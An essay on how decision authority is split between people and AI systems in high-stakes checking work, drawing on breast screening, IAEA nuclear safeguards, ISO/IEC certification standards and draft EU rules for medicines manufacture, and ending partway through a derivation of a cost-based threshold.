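# Dividing decision authority between people and AI in high-stakes checking work

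## The parts of a checking job and the proposal to divide them

Checking work means finding out whether something meets a standard. Boiler inspectors, company auditors, bodies that certify medical devices, and doctors who read screening X-rays all do it. Its organised form is called conformity assessment, in which people use testing, inspection or certification to check products, processes, organisations or other people against a standard. Much of the work is measurement and comparison, and AI systems can now do some of the parts that used to need a trained person. An organisation that brings in such a system has to allocate decision rights, meaning the recognised authority to settle particular questions within a process. One proposal assigns measuring and verifying to AI, and goals, trade-offs and responsibility to people. Whether this division is sensible depends on what a checking job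 contains.

### One mammogram, two readers

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read each one separately, and a third doctor or a joint discussion settles any disagreement. This process involves many decisions, although from outside it looks like a single judgement made twice for safety.

Long before the woman arrived, somebody decided which women to invite and which signs the readers should look for. On the day, a radiographer decides whether the images are good enough to read. Each reader decides what the image shows, such as a cluster of calcium specks, and how suspicious it looks. Somebody has also decided how suspicious an image must look to justify a recall, and what happens when the readers disagree. Someone then decides whether to recall this woman for more tests, and someone is accountable if she later turns out to have a cancer that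 both readers missed.

The specks are a finding, which is what a check shows about the thing checked. The recall is a verdict, which has consequences. The threshold, or pass mark, is the score or measured value at which the verdict changes.

Lowering the threshold for flagging a case catches more cancers but also flags more healthy women. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. A reader flags 80 of those 100, so the reader's sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the check flags, is 80%. The other 20 are misses (diseased cases that the check passes). The reader also flags 3% of the 9,900 healthy women, which produces 297 false alarms (sound cases that the check flags). Now suppose the reader becomes more cautious and lowers the threshold, flagging 90 of the cancers and 6% of the healthy women, or 594. Ten more women have their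 cancer found, and 297 more healthy women get a frightening letter, about 30 for each extra cancer. No one can tell from the images whether that is a good exchange.

The rule for combining two readers has a similar effect, but it is less visible. Suppose two readers both perform like the first one and their errors are independent. If the programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, it finds 96 of the 100 cancers and raises about 585 false alarms. If it recalls only those whom both flag, it finds 64 and raises about 9. Changing the rule increases the misses from 4 to 36, even though each reader's skill and threshold stay the same. The real difference is smaller because readers' errors are not independent, since the same faint cancers are hard for everybody.

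### The proposal, weak and strong

Under the proposal, AI measures, verifies, and reports whether a case conforms to the specification, which is the written standard. Verifying means checking by evidence whether the case meets a stated requirement. People decide the standard's purpose and contents, settle trade-offs such as the 30-to-1 exchange above, and bear the responsibility when the result is wrong.

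This leaves open when people do their part. In the weak version, people decide at design time. They choose the signs, the threshold and the rule for disagreements, and the system then applies them to each woman. In the strong version, a person also decides every case, using the AI's findings as evidence. For the 10,000 mammograms, people would make perhaps a dozen decisions in the weak version, and the same dozen plus 10,000 more in the strong version.

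The strong version closely resembles a position in the literature on "meaningful human control", an idea that grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) want people to define the goals of an AI system and keep final authority over crucial choices, especially where life or social justice is at stake. How much authority people keep depends on the risk. AI may decide low-risk routine matters alone, propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and serve only as a support tool in high-risk operations. Liu and Xu therefore hold the strong version only for high stakes. They also allow that human accountability can survive without constant operational control by a person, which lends some support to the weak version. They acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition.

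A decision made at design time applies evenly, and anyone can inspect and dispute it. But the people who wrote the specification did not foresee every case, such as the woman with scar tissue from an unusual operation, and a badly chosen threshold repeats its error 10,000 times. A person who looks at each case can catch the unusual ones, but only if that person is really making the decision.

*From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) adopts a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. A radiologist who signs off an AI recommendation on each of the 10,000 mammograms has formal authority over all of them. Suppose 120 of the recommendations are wrong and she corrects 6. In the other 114 cases, the AI's error became the signed verdict.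 Her overall correction rate would not reveal this, because someone who agrees with good advice also corrects very little. Her real authority depends on what she does when the advice is bad. Time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, both make it harder for her to correct bad advice.

Liu and Xu require that a physician's correction of an AI diagnosis take effect. This rule is sensible, but it secures only the formal authority to override the AI, which a physician may never use. There is also little research on the subject. Of the 120 papers on AI and workplace design in Espinal Maya's review, 14 dealt directly with the allocation of decision authority.

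### Dividing the work by ability

The older way to divide such a job is to ask whether people or machines do each part better. This approach usually starts from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine colleagues for American aviation planners. The report lists what people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation) and doing many things at once.

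AI systems now read mammograms in screening trials, although that list would assign the work to people, both because the signs are faint and because they form patterns. A fixed list reflects the technology of its year, and Fitts and his colleagues warned that they could not foresee what machines engineers might build.

The same report contains an early, related proposal for "checking, verifying, and monitoring" equipment that would make it impossible for a controller to put two aircraft in the same block of space. It argues that people are poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity and sometimes fall asleep, and concludes that in general "machines should monitor humans". This supports giving AI the checking, but it raises a problem for the strong version of the proposal, where a person approves thousands of machine outputs that are nearly all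 correct, because that work is also monitoring.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to such lists altogether ("MABA-MABA" is short for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that automation transforms the work and that people adapt their skills and routines to it, whereas a list implies that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else. A radiologist who reads only the images that an AI has marked as difficult is doing a different job from the one she trained for, and her old performance figures may not apply to it.

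*Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), describes three strategies for allocating tasks: automate everything possible, give each function to the most capable agent, or maximise economic efficiency. Any of the three, including allocation by ability, can leave people without final control, which the chapter calls the authority problem.

The proposal only partly avoids the problem of the ageing list. People should decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, because the women who live with the results can hold people to account for that decision. This reason would still hold even if a machine became very good at the arithmetic. The other half of the proposal, that AI should do the measuring because it measures well, is still a claim of Fitts's kind, so somebody has to test it for each task and again when the system changes.

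### Three ways to take the job apart

To say where the line falls, one needs names for the parts. Three existing schemes supply them, each made for a different purpose.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testers, inspectors and certifiers, divides their work into a sequence of steps. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish it, and they confirmed the edition in September 2025. *Selection* is choosing and collecting the material or data to examine. *Determination* is finding out the object's characteristics, for example by a test or an inspection. *Review* is considering whether those two steps were suitable and adequate, and what their results show. *Decision* is the conclusion that the object has or has not been shown to meet the requirements, and *attestation* is issuing a statement that it has.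 *Surveillance* then repeats the activities to keep the statement valid, much as a woman comes back for the next screening round. ISO/IEC's *Evaluation* (2012) uses "evaluation" as a joint name for selection and determination.

Conformity assessment in the ISO/IEC sense includes the decision and the attestation, so handing all of it to an AI would include handing over the verdict. The proposal covers only the checking. Determination can also involve judgement, because ISO/IEC lets an inspector use professional judgement to assess conformity with general requirements, such as "no suspicious change", as opposed to detailed ones, such as "no crack longer than two millimetres". A system that checks against a general requirement therefore takes over some of the judgement along with the measuring.

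The second scheme, used by engineers who study automation, comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Its four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. Hornbæk and colleagues explain that decision differs from analysis because a system that decides must make assumptions, stated or unstated, about costs and values. The proposal draws its boundary in almost exactly the same place.

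The scheme also grades automation from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it acts alone and ignores the person. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and from level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, if at all. The strong version of the proposal stops at level 5, while the weak version permits level 7 or higher in individual cases. Level 6 is ambiguous because it treats silence as consent, and a busy radiologist may be silent for reasons other than agreement.

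The third scheme comes from the economics of the firm. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked how large companies survive when the managers who make the decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. They split a decision into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly). Initiation and implementation, which are usually done together, make up "decision management", and ratification and monitoring make up "decision control". They argued that such organisations survive by separating management from control, so that no single agent is solely responsible for both in the same decision.

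An AI system bears none of the consequences of a missed cancer. By this reasoning, it may propose a recall and send the letter, but it should not also approve the recall or evaluate its own record. The analogy is loose because Fama and Jensen worried about managers with interests of their own, while the usual worry with an image-reading system is error. However, the risk of error is also a reason for an independent check.

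In their theory, however, combining management and control is efficient when the detailed knowledge behind a decision sits with one or a few people and is hard to pass on. Making those people bear the losses then protects everyone else. An AI that detects a pattern no radiologist can see has this kind of knowledge, and a person asked to ratify its proposal has little basis for judging it. But nobody can make a machine bear the loss, so this protection is not available for an AI's decisions.

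The mammogram fits the three schemes roughly like this:

| Part of the job | ISO/IEC | Parasuraman and colleagues | Fama and Jensen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the signs and the threshold | Before the sequence | Before the stages | A separate decision with its own four steps |
| Taking usable images | Selection | Acquisition | Groundwork for initiation |
| Reading each image and rating suspicion | Determination | Analysis | Initiation, once a reader proposes a recall |
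| Comparing the two readings | Review | Decision | Ratification |
| Choosing whether to recall | Decision | Decision | Ratification |
| Sending the result | Attestation, if all clear | Action | Implementation |
| Tracking the readers' misses and false alarms | Outside the sequence | Outside the stages | Monitoring |
| Answering for a miss | No place | No place | No place |

The proposal's line runs below the third row, where all three schemes have a boundary, which is some evidence that the line is a natural one. But it is easy to cross without noticing. An AI that gives each image a suspicion score from 0 to 100 leaves people to set the threshold. An AI that marks images "suspicious" or "clear" has already applied a threshold, somewhere in the third row. If no doctor looks at the clear images, the verdict on those women is complete before any person has ratified it.

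The last row is empty in all three columns. Fama and Jensen come nearest to filling it because they ask who bears the financial risk that remains after everyone else has received their agreed payment. But when a cancer is missed, the woman who has it bears most of the loss, and she made none of the decisions in the table. An organisation still has to name who is accountable to her, however it divides the other rows.

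## Where inspection and certification bodies draw the line

Nuclear inspectors, certifiers and medicines manufacturers separated checking from deciding long before AI could do any of the checking. All three now have to settle what AI may do, and they have set different limits.

### Nuclear safeguards

Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks that the declaration is correct and complete, and that nobody has diverted material to weapons. Inspectors count and sample the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. Analysts combine the inspectors' findings with other information about the state, and the agency's secretariat draws a conclusion about the state once a year. If inspectors report non-compliance, the Director General must pass the report to the Board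 of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. The Board decides whether the state has failed to comply and, if so, reports it to the UN Security Council.

The Board's decision, usually called a "finding" of non-compliance, is a political verdict. In November 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had failed over a long period to meet its safeguards obligations. The Board waited while France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated with Iran, a choice of timing that no measurement could have settled. It found Iran non-compliant in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions.

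Inspectors from Euratom, which runs the EU's own nuclear safeguards, review thousands of hours of footage from cameras in the EU's nuclear installations. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, describes an AI tool that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. The tool can cut the number of events that need focused manual review from 700 in six months to 11. The centre writes that inspectors keep full control over the outcome of the review.

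The inspectors decide what to conclude about the 11 events, but if nobody looks closely at the other 689, the tool has in effect cleared them, and the inspectors' authority over those is only formal. The Joint Research Centre writes that, after long testing with the inspectors, the tool still detects everything that matters, but it gives no count of misses. Ordinary use would not provide that count, because real diversions are so rare that the tool could miss them for years without anyone noticing. Inspectors therefore have to test it on staged events or on routine fuel movements they already know about.

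The alternative to the tool is a person, and people who watch hours of uneventful video also miss things. Fitts and his colleagues' point about bored human monitors applies to a video room as well as to a control tower. The tool may well be the better filter, but it still decides which events a person will see, a decision inspectors used to make.

The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* summarises a January 2025 workshop at which 30 outside experts advised the agency's safeguards department. The summary credits AI with gains in reviewing footage and in finding and ranking open-source information, but says that AI "cannot replace IAEA analysts and inspectors nor recommend safeguards conclusions". This is the workshop's view, not agency policy, although the department planned to use the results in writing its internal AI rules.

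The ban covers the word "recommend", so it is stricter than the strong version of the proposal, which lets an AI suggest a verdict for a person to accept or refuse. Analysts can't defer to a suggested conclusion they never receive, so the ban gives some protection against automation bias at the last step, but not earlier, when the filter chooses which events reach them.

The summary gives two kinds of reason. The first concerns ability: AI does not reason, it cannot tell correlation from causation, and hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) are inevitable in generative AI. The claim that AI does not reason has become hard to defend in under two years, and a rule based on it would have become hard to defend too. The second is a need to "maintain human control of safeguards processes", including findings and conclusions, which does not diminish as models improve.

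Authority is harder to divide between people and AI when the task is to check whether a declaration is complete than when it is to check whether it is correct. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes how the IAEA uses machine learning on satellite images and scientific publications to look for activities that a state has not declared. Inspectors can check correctness against the declaration itself, but they have no such list for completeness, so somebody has to judge which unexplained building or research paper deserves attention. A system that ranks the candidates makes part of that judgement. The laboratory also warns of fake information and manipulated satellite images, which a state could use to distort the ranking and hide undeclared activities.

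### Accredited certification

A certification body checks a product, process or person against a standard and issues a certificate. An accreditation body checks the certification body against a standard for certifiers.

ISO/IEC 17065, the 2012 standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, separates evaluation from decision for reasons unrelated to AI. One or more people evaluate the product. People who took no part in the evaluation then review the results and make the certification decision, and one person may do both. The rule protects against an evaluator who has become attached to a conclusion, or friendly with the client, after weeks on the case. Accreditation bodies apply the same idea to their own work. Bryant and Benson (2026), in *Safeguarding impartiality and trust*, describe the decision-maker at UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, as a critical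 safeguard of impartiality.

An AI evaluator and a human decider satisfy the rule that separates evaluation from decision. But this rule used to guarantee that at least two people had studied the file. With an AI as evaluator, there may be only one, and that person sees the product through the AI's report.

ISO/IEC 17024 covers bodies that certify people, such as welders, and its new edition has rules written specifically for AI. European Accreditation, the association of European accreditation bodies, gives the publication date as 1 April 2026. In the draft that ISO (2025) circulated, a body that uses AI for any part of the certification process has to meet six conditions:

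- verify, manage and monitor the AI
- validate its outcomes with subject experts
- make sure that staff are competent to oversee and use it
- provide human oversight
- demonstrate that the use of AI is valid, reliable and fair
- disclose the use, and obtain an acknowledgement, where candidates interact with the AI

Other clauses of the draft require the body to control bias and to publish how far it uses AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Conformity Assessment* (Anastasopoulos, 2026) maps the same six-part clause in the later final draft. ISO (2026) lists the AI requirements among the main changes in the finished standard.

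The permitted uses of AI are broad. The finished standard allows an AI to invigilate examinations. *AI and the Revised ISO/IEC 17024*, a briefing from the American accreditation body ANAB, also lists assessment, handling complaints and appeals, and developing certification schemes as places where AI may affect the work. Scheme development lies outside the proposal, because a scheme contains the requirements themselves. But the standard defines an examiner as a *person* who conducts and scores an examination that "requires judgement on the competence of persons". An AI that marks an oral examination is therefore doing work the definition assigns to a person, which is not the case for a machine that marks a multiple-choice paper.

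ISO's 2025 draft does not clearly reserve the verdict to a person. The certification body may not delegate or outsource its decisions, but the body is a legal entity, and software running under the body's control is arguably not a delegate. The AI clause applies to "any part of the certification process", which ISO defines to include the decision on certification. Read alone, that clause would let an AI grant a certificate under human oversight. The word "personnel" in another clause prevents this, because personnel are by definition individuals. That clause requires the personnel who make the decision to be competent and not to have examined or trained the candidate. The drafters seem to have assumed that a person would decide.

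Others read the text more strictly. ANSI's *How NIST AI Framework Can be Used for ISO/IEC 17024 Compliance* presents AI as a supportive tool and "not as an autonomous agent that replaces human judgment". Anastasopoulos takes the oversight condition to mean that human authority must remain decisive. The condition itself only requires the body to provide human oversight, which could equally mean having someone sample a few decisions each month. The industry's own definition is similarly ambiguous. TIC Council (2026), which represents testing, inspection and certification companies, defines "human-in-the-loop" as requiring human "approval, input or supervision" at defined decision points. Approval fits the stricter reading, but supervision could fit either that reading or occasional sampling.

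Inspection bodies follow ISO/IEC 17020, whose new edition appeared on 31 March 2026. European Accreditation lists new provisions on data and information control among the changes to the standard, but mentions AI only for ISO/IEC 17024. According to Anastasopoulos, the 2025 draft of 17020 treats AI as part of an inspection body's controlled equipment and requires the body to validate and revalidate it, protect its data, and define which AI-generated data it accepts as evidence. Inspectors already treat pressure gauges this way. This approach fits the proposal well when the AI produces readings, but less well when it produces a verdict such as "pass".

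None of this takes effect immediately. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Transition Policy* (2026), for example, gives IAS-accredited personnel certification bodies until 27 March 2029 to be assessed against the new edition.

In *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025), the accreditation body UKAS advises certifiers, inspectors and laboratories to make someone responsible for deciding that an AI system is fit for purpose, to validate the system before use, and to withdraw it when its results look questionable. If the system has produced bad results, the organisation should work out how they affected earlier verdicts and recall work where necessary. The bulletin does not reserve the verdict for a person, and it mentions a human in the loop only once, in a note, as one possible remedy for over-reliance.

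UKAS and its German counterpart, DAkkS, jointly issued the second bulletin in March 2026 under the same title. UKAS and DAkkS (2026) distinguish administrative support, advice to a human decision-maker, and "any attempt to delegate decisions to AI". The same tool can fall into either of the first two categories. Translating office emails is administrative support, but translating technical documents for an evaluation can change the result, so the organisation has to validate an AI used for that. Final decisions on conformity "must not be delegated to an AI system under current accreditation frameworks", and this ban covers the review of the evidence as well as the decision that follows. UKAS and DAkkS therefore draw the line between determination and review, as the proposal does.

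The ban applies "under current accreditation frameworks". The bulletin creates no new requirements, and UKAS and DAkkS derive the ban from standards that already assign the decision to a competent person. They write that it holds whatever the system's technical qualities, and they do not argue that an AI would decide worse. If ISO rewrote those clauses, the ban would lose its basis. A companion note, UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (2026), already seems less absolute, because it asks organisations to report how much they rely on AI, up to "any level of automated decision-making".

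### Medicines manufacture

European medicines law requires each manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, a named individual with prescribed training and experience. Before each batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify that the manufacturer made and tested it in line with the law and the product's licence. She can rely on other people's tests and audits and delegate much of the checking, but she cannot delegate the certification. Her decision follows many smaller ones, such as whether a vial has a crack or whether a departure from procedure was serious.

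Draft Annex 22, which would add rules on AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), deals mostly with those smaller verdicts. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates. The draft went out for comment in July 2025.

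The European draft rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) restrict AI mainly by type of model. They cover only models that are both static, meaning their parameters stay fixed during use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*). Under the draft, generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. They may be used for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking the output.

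The draft draws a different line from the proposal's. A frozen, deterministic model could reject cracked vials without anyone approving each rejection, if the manufacturer had shown it to be at least as good as the process it replaced. (Drapeau doubts that most manufacturers know how good that process was, because few have measured their own staff's error rate.) The draft requires human review mainly where there has been less testing. If a model only informs a human decision and the manufacturer has tested it less, the draft has the manufacturer monitor the operator's training and consistency "like any other manual process", and possibly have someone review every output.

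The manufacturer can therefore do less testing if it adds more human review, but this works only if the reviewer catches what the tests would have caught. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* gives a discouraging example. Sachin Bhandari, the consultant who wrote the column, advised a manufacturer whose AI tool read reports of deviations from procedure and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved every classification. A periodic review then showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool rated events low, or at most medium, when it did not find words such as "sterile". Each classification had looked reasonable on its own, and the pattern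 appeared only when someone compared several months of them.

This is one consultant's account of one client, and it includes no counts. But it shows the strong version in practice, because a person with formal authority approved each case and a systematic error still got through.

The exclusion of generative AI has a more technical basis. Drapeau goes through four of the draft's controls and shows why each is hard to apply to a large language model that a manufacturer rents from a supplier:

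- The manufacturer must keep test cases out of the training data, but it cannot inspect what the supplier trained on.
- It must record which features drove an output, but a model's account of its own reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the answer.
- It should have the model mark uncertain cases "undecided", but a language model can give a wrong answer a high probability.
- It must control changes to the model, but the supplier can alter the model without the manufacturer seeing it.

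Drapeau nevertheless thinks determinism is the wrong test. People are variable too, and manufacturers manage this by qualifying them for particular tasks, watching their performance and making a named person accountable. He would have manufacturers qualify each combination of person, system version and task, and start again when any of the three changes. The comparison with people is imperfect because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as the packaging site found, while different inspectors make partly different ones. A supplier can also replace the model overnight, whereas replacing a workforce takes time.

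Industry objected to the exclusion as well. EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments on the draft. ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers, asked the drafters to set expectations for adaptive and probabilistic models instead of ruling them out of critical uses. GMP Publishing (2026), summarising a conference talk by EMA's Brendan Cuddy, reports that many respondents wanted a risk-based approach with no categorical ban.

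EMA reopened the question at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. In the programme, *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*, EMA asked experts how guardrails (technical controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors) could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and how much human oversight would still be necessary with them in place. It also asked whether there are "classes of critical decisions where no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient". That question is much closer to the proposal than the draft was, because it is about classes of decisions rather than classes of models. In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November, so the exclusion is a proposed rule, and the final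 version may soften it.

Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The AI had written the standard, a task the proposal reserves for people.

### How much one human verdict covers

Set side by side, the three systems give the main decision rights to these people and bodies:

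| Decision | Nuclear safeguards | Certification of people | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the requirements are | States, by agreement with the IAEA | The scheme's owner, with experts and interested parties | Legislators and licensing authorities |
| Which items need a closer look | Inspectors, now partly an AI filter | Examiners, who are people, and invigilators or an invigilating AI | Operators, or a tested static model |
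| What the evidence shows overall | IAEA secretariat | A person who did not examine the candidate | Qualified Person, relying on others' checks |
| The final verdict | Board of Governors | The same person, for the certification body | Qualified Person |
| What one verdict covers | A state | A candidate | A batch |

The last row matters for the choice between the weak and strong versions. In the strong version a person decides every case, but a "case" can be a vial or a batch, a few minutes of video or a country. In safeguards and medicines, a person decides on the large unit and machines settle many of the small ones inside it, so the strong version applies to the large unit and the weak version to the small ones. A Qualified Person's verdict on a batch is useful because some problems, such as a sudden rise in rejected vials, are visible at that level, but she has no way to notice one bad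 vial that the camera passed.

Breast screening has no such upper level for the patient, because each verdict covers one woman. A good monthly figure for the whole clinic does not help a woman whose cancer the system missed. The closest parallel is certification of people, where UKAS and DAkkS require a person to give every verdict.

### Which reasons support which version

Advocates of the line rely on several reasons, and they do not all support a human decision in every case.

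The weakest reason for reserving decisions for people is that people and AI have different strengths. The IAEA workshop summary describes AI as making up for human limits such as memory, while people supply judgement. Like Fitts's list, this division needs testing for each task, and the tests might favour the AI alone, so it cannot justify permanently reserving decisions for people. UKAS and DAkkS avoid this problem because their ban applies however good the system is.

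Legitimacy concerns who is entitled to decide, which depends on how much the specification leaves open. The IAEA's Board may weigh negotiations, precedents and consequences that no safeguards agreement lists. States gave that discretion to the Board, so it has to vote on each case, and legitimacy here supports the strong version. A certifier has almost no such discretion. In ISO's draft, the certification body must confine its decision to the scheme's requirements and show that the scheme's development involved subject experts and fairly represented the interested parties. Those people supplied the legitimacy when they settled the requirements and the pass mark. An official who added her own view of a welder would exceed her authority. For certificates of this kind, then, legitimacy supports human control only of the scheme's design.

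General requirements, such as "no suspicious change", fall between these two, because they leave part of the value judgement to each case.

Contestability means that people affected by a verdict can challenge it. UKAS wants people with no earlier involvement to make or approve decisions on complaints about AI outputs. This requires a record good enough to reconstruct what happened, but it requires a person only for disputed cases, so it fits the weak version with an appeal added.

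However, appeals correct only the errors that someone has reason to contest. A welder who is wrongly failed will complain, but nobody will contest a wrongful pass, including the people who later walk under the weld. In cancer screening, a healthy woman recalled after a false alarm learns within weeks that nothing was wrong, while a woman whose cancer was missed has no reason to challenge a reassuring letter. The right to appeal therefore offers little protection against misses, which are often the worse error in safety work.

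The demand for a personally accountable human is strongest in medicines. Drapeau writes that "accountability does not divide", meaning that a person and a model can share the work but not the signature. European authorities can discipline a Qualified Person who fails in her duties, so she has a personal reason to refuse a doubtful batch even when her employer wants to sell it. This supports having a person decide on each batch. But an organisation can also answer for verdicts that no individual made. ISO's draft requires a certification body to be a legal entity that can be held legally responsible. According to Anastasopoulos, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17067, on certification schemes, goes further. If automated tools alone carry out an assessment, it treats those who design, deploy or operate the tools as carrying it out indirectly. Under either arrangement, an injured person can hold someone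 to account, subject to the law on liability. An individual signature also gives the signer a reason to refuse before harm occurs, but that helps little if the signer has no time to look or no basis for doubting the machine.

Containment of error supports the strong version only if the second reviewer is able to find the mistake. A second look can then stop the mistake before it has consequences, which is what the rule in ISO/IEC 17065 depends on. Someone who knows the candidate's history or can examine the product again may find an odd case that the AI misread. Someone who reads only the AI's summary probably will not, and the quality team that approved the packaging site's deviations did not. That error was contained by a comparison across months of cases, followed by a rule that the manufacturer must assess the tool before using it at a new site. Both measures belong to the weak version,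 as do UKAS's provisions for withdrawing a faulty system and reviewing its earlier verdicts.

Correcting a mistake later helps only if the harm has not already happened. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, often before anyone has suffered. A manufacturer can recall a batch but not the doses that patients have already taken. A clinic that discovers that its AI has been missing certain cases can invite the affected women back, but perhaps a year later, which is too late for some of them. The case for having a person check each verdict is therefore stronger where mistakes are hard to undo, provided that the person has something to go on besides the AI's answer.

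## The value judgements in a pass mark

The accreditation bodies' ban and the proposal both separate checking from deciding. People usually defend this separation with an argument that is partly correct. They say that a check establishes a fact, while a decision depends on what somebody values, so an organisation could hand over all its checking without handing over any values. The error in this argument affects what an AI should report and who should approve its design.

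### Facts for machines, values for people

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so a patient should want the most accurate reader available, human or not. Immigration policy is different, he argues, because people's values conflict and there is no single right answer. Schneier expects factual tasks to go the way of chess, where a good player with a good computer beat either alone for some years, and then the computer alone became the strongest. He describes the weak version of the proposal with a referral rule added, in which people would work out the rules, and machines would apply them and send back the hard cases.

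A recall for more tests falls between those two examples. Whether the woman has cancer is a question of fact, but nobody knows the answer when the letter goes out.

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) splits a decision under uncertainty into prediction, which uses known information to generate new information, and judgment, which works out the payoff of each action in each possible situation. Its example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is genuine, it needs to know only that approving is better for a genuine payment and refusing is better for a fraudulent one. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer and how much by paying a thief.

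The same goes for a machine that reports a liver mass as 66.6% likely to be benign, 33.3% likely to be malignant and 0.1% likely not to be real. To decide whether to do a biopsy, the doctor also needs to know how good or bad it would be to do one, or to leave the mass alone, in each of the three cases.

I think this is the best version of the claim because it specifies that the machine must provide the probabilities and people must judge how bad each kind of error would be.

 

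The weak point in Agrawal and colleagues' argument is the assumption that only people can do the judging. They defend it by saying that AI had no way, outside simple closed environments, to work out people's payoffs. Like Fitts's list, that is a claim about ability, and it will become outdated in the same way. An AI that interviewed a thousand women could probably estimate how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. But the estimate would only describe what those women want, and somebody with the authority to set the programme's policy would still have to adopt it.

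### Rudner's objection and Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, denied that anyone can establish facts without weighing values. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
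3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements in the course of doing science.

Rudner took his main examples from industrial quality control. A tester should be very confident before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but needs much less confidence to accept a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles. Philosophers call the chance of a harmful mistake in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

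There were easier arguments for the same conclusion, such as that scientists have personal biases or choose which problems to study. Rudner thought these too weak, because an opponent can reply that biases are a failure of method and that the choice of problem comes before the science starts. His own argument concerns the step that opponents regarded as purely factual.

In checking work, "conforms" is the accepted hypothesis, and the threshold is the standard of sufficient evidence.

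In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Richard Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. Suppose a clean sample from a batch of polio vaccine makes it probable that the whole batch is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but too low for a physician inoculating children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the batch will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is too strict for anybody with less at stake. Jeffrey would have the scientist report the probability and let the vet and the physician each decide.

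Jeffrey admitted that science does not appear to work this way. Physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a degree of confirmation. His advice to report degrees of confirmation suits AI checking much better, because a machine can easily attach a number to each of 10,000 images.

When a threshold is built into an inspection finding, people who reuse the finding for another purpose may lack information they need. If a laboratory passes a pump for garden use and a hospital later buys it relying on the certificate, the hospital's engineer needs the probability of a fault, which a "pass" does not give. Nothing is lost if the finding serves only one purpose, such as releasing a batch, and Jeffrey conceded that in quality control the intended action is usually clear from the context.

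### From costs to a threshold

With a probability from the machine and costs from people, the threshold follows by arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that an item is faulty, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, each compared with the correct verdict on the same item. An inspector who passes the item expects to lose *p* × *M*. One who rejects it expects to lose (1 − *p*) × *F*. Rejecting is at least as good when

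*p* × *M* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *F*,

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*).

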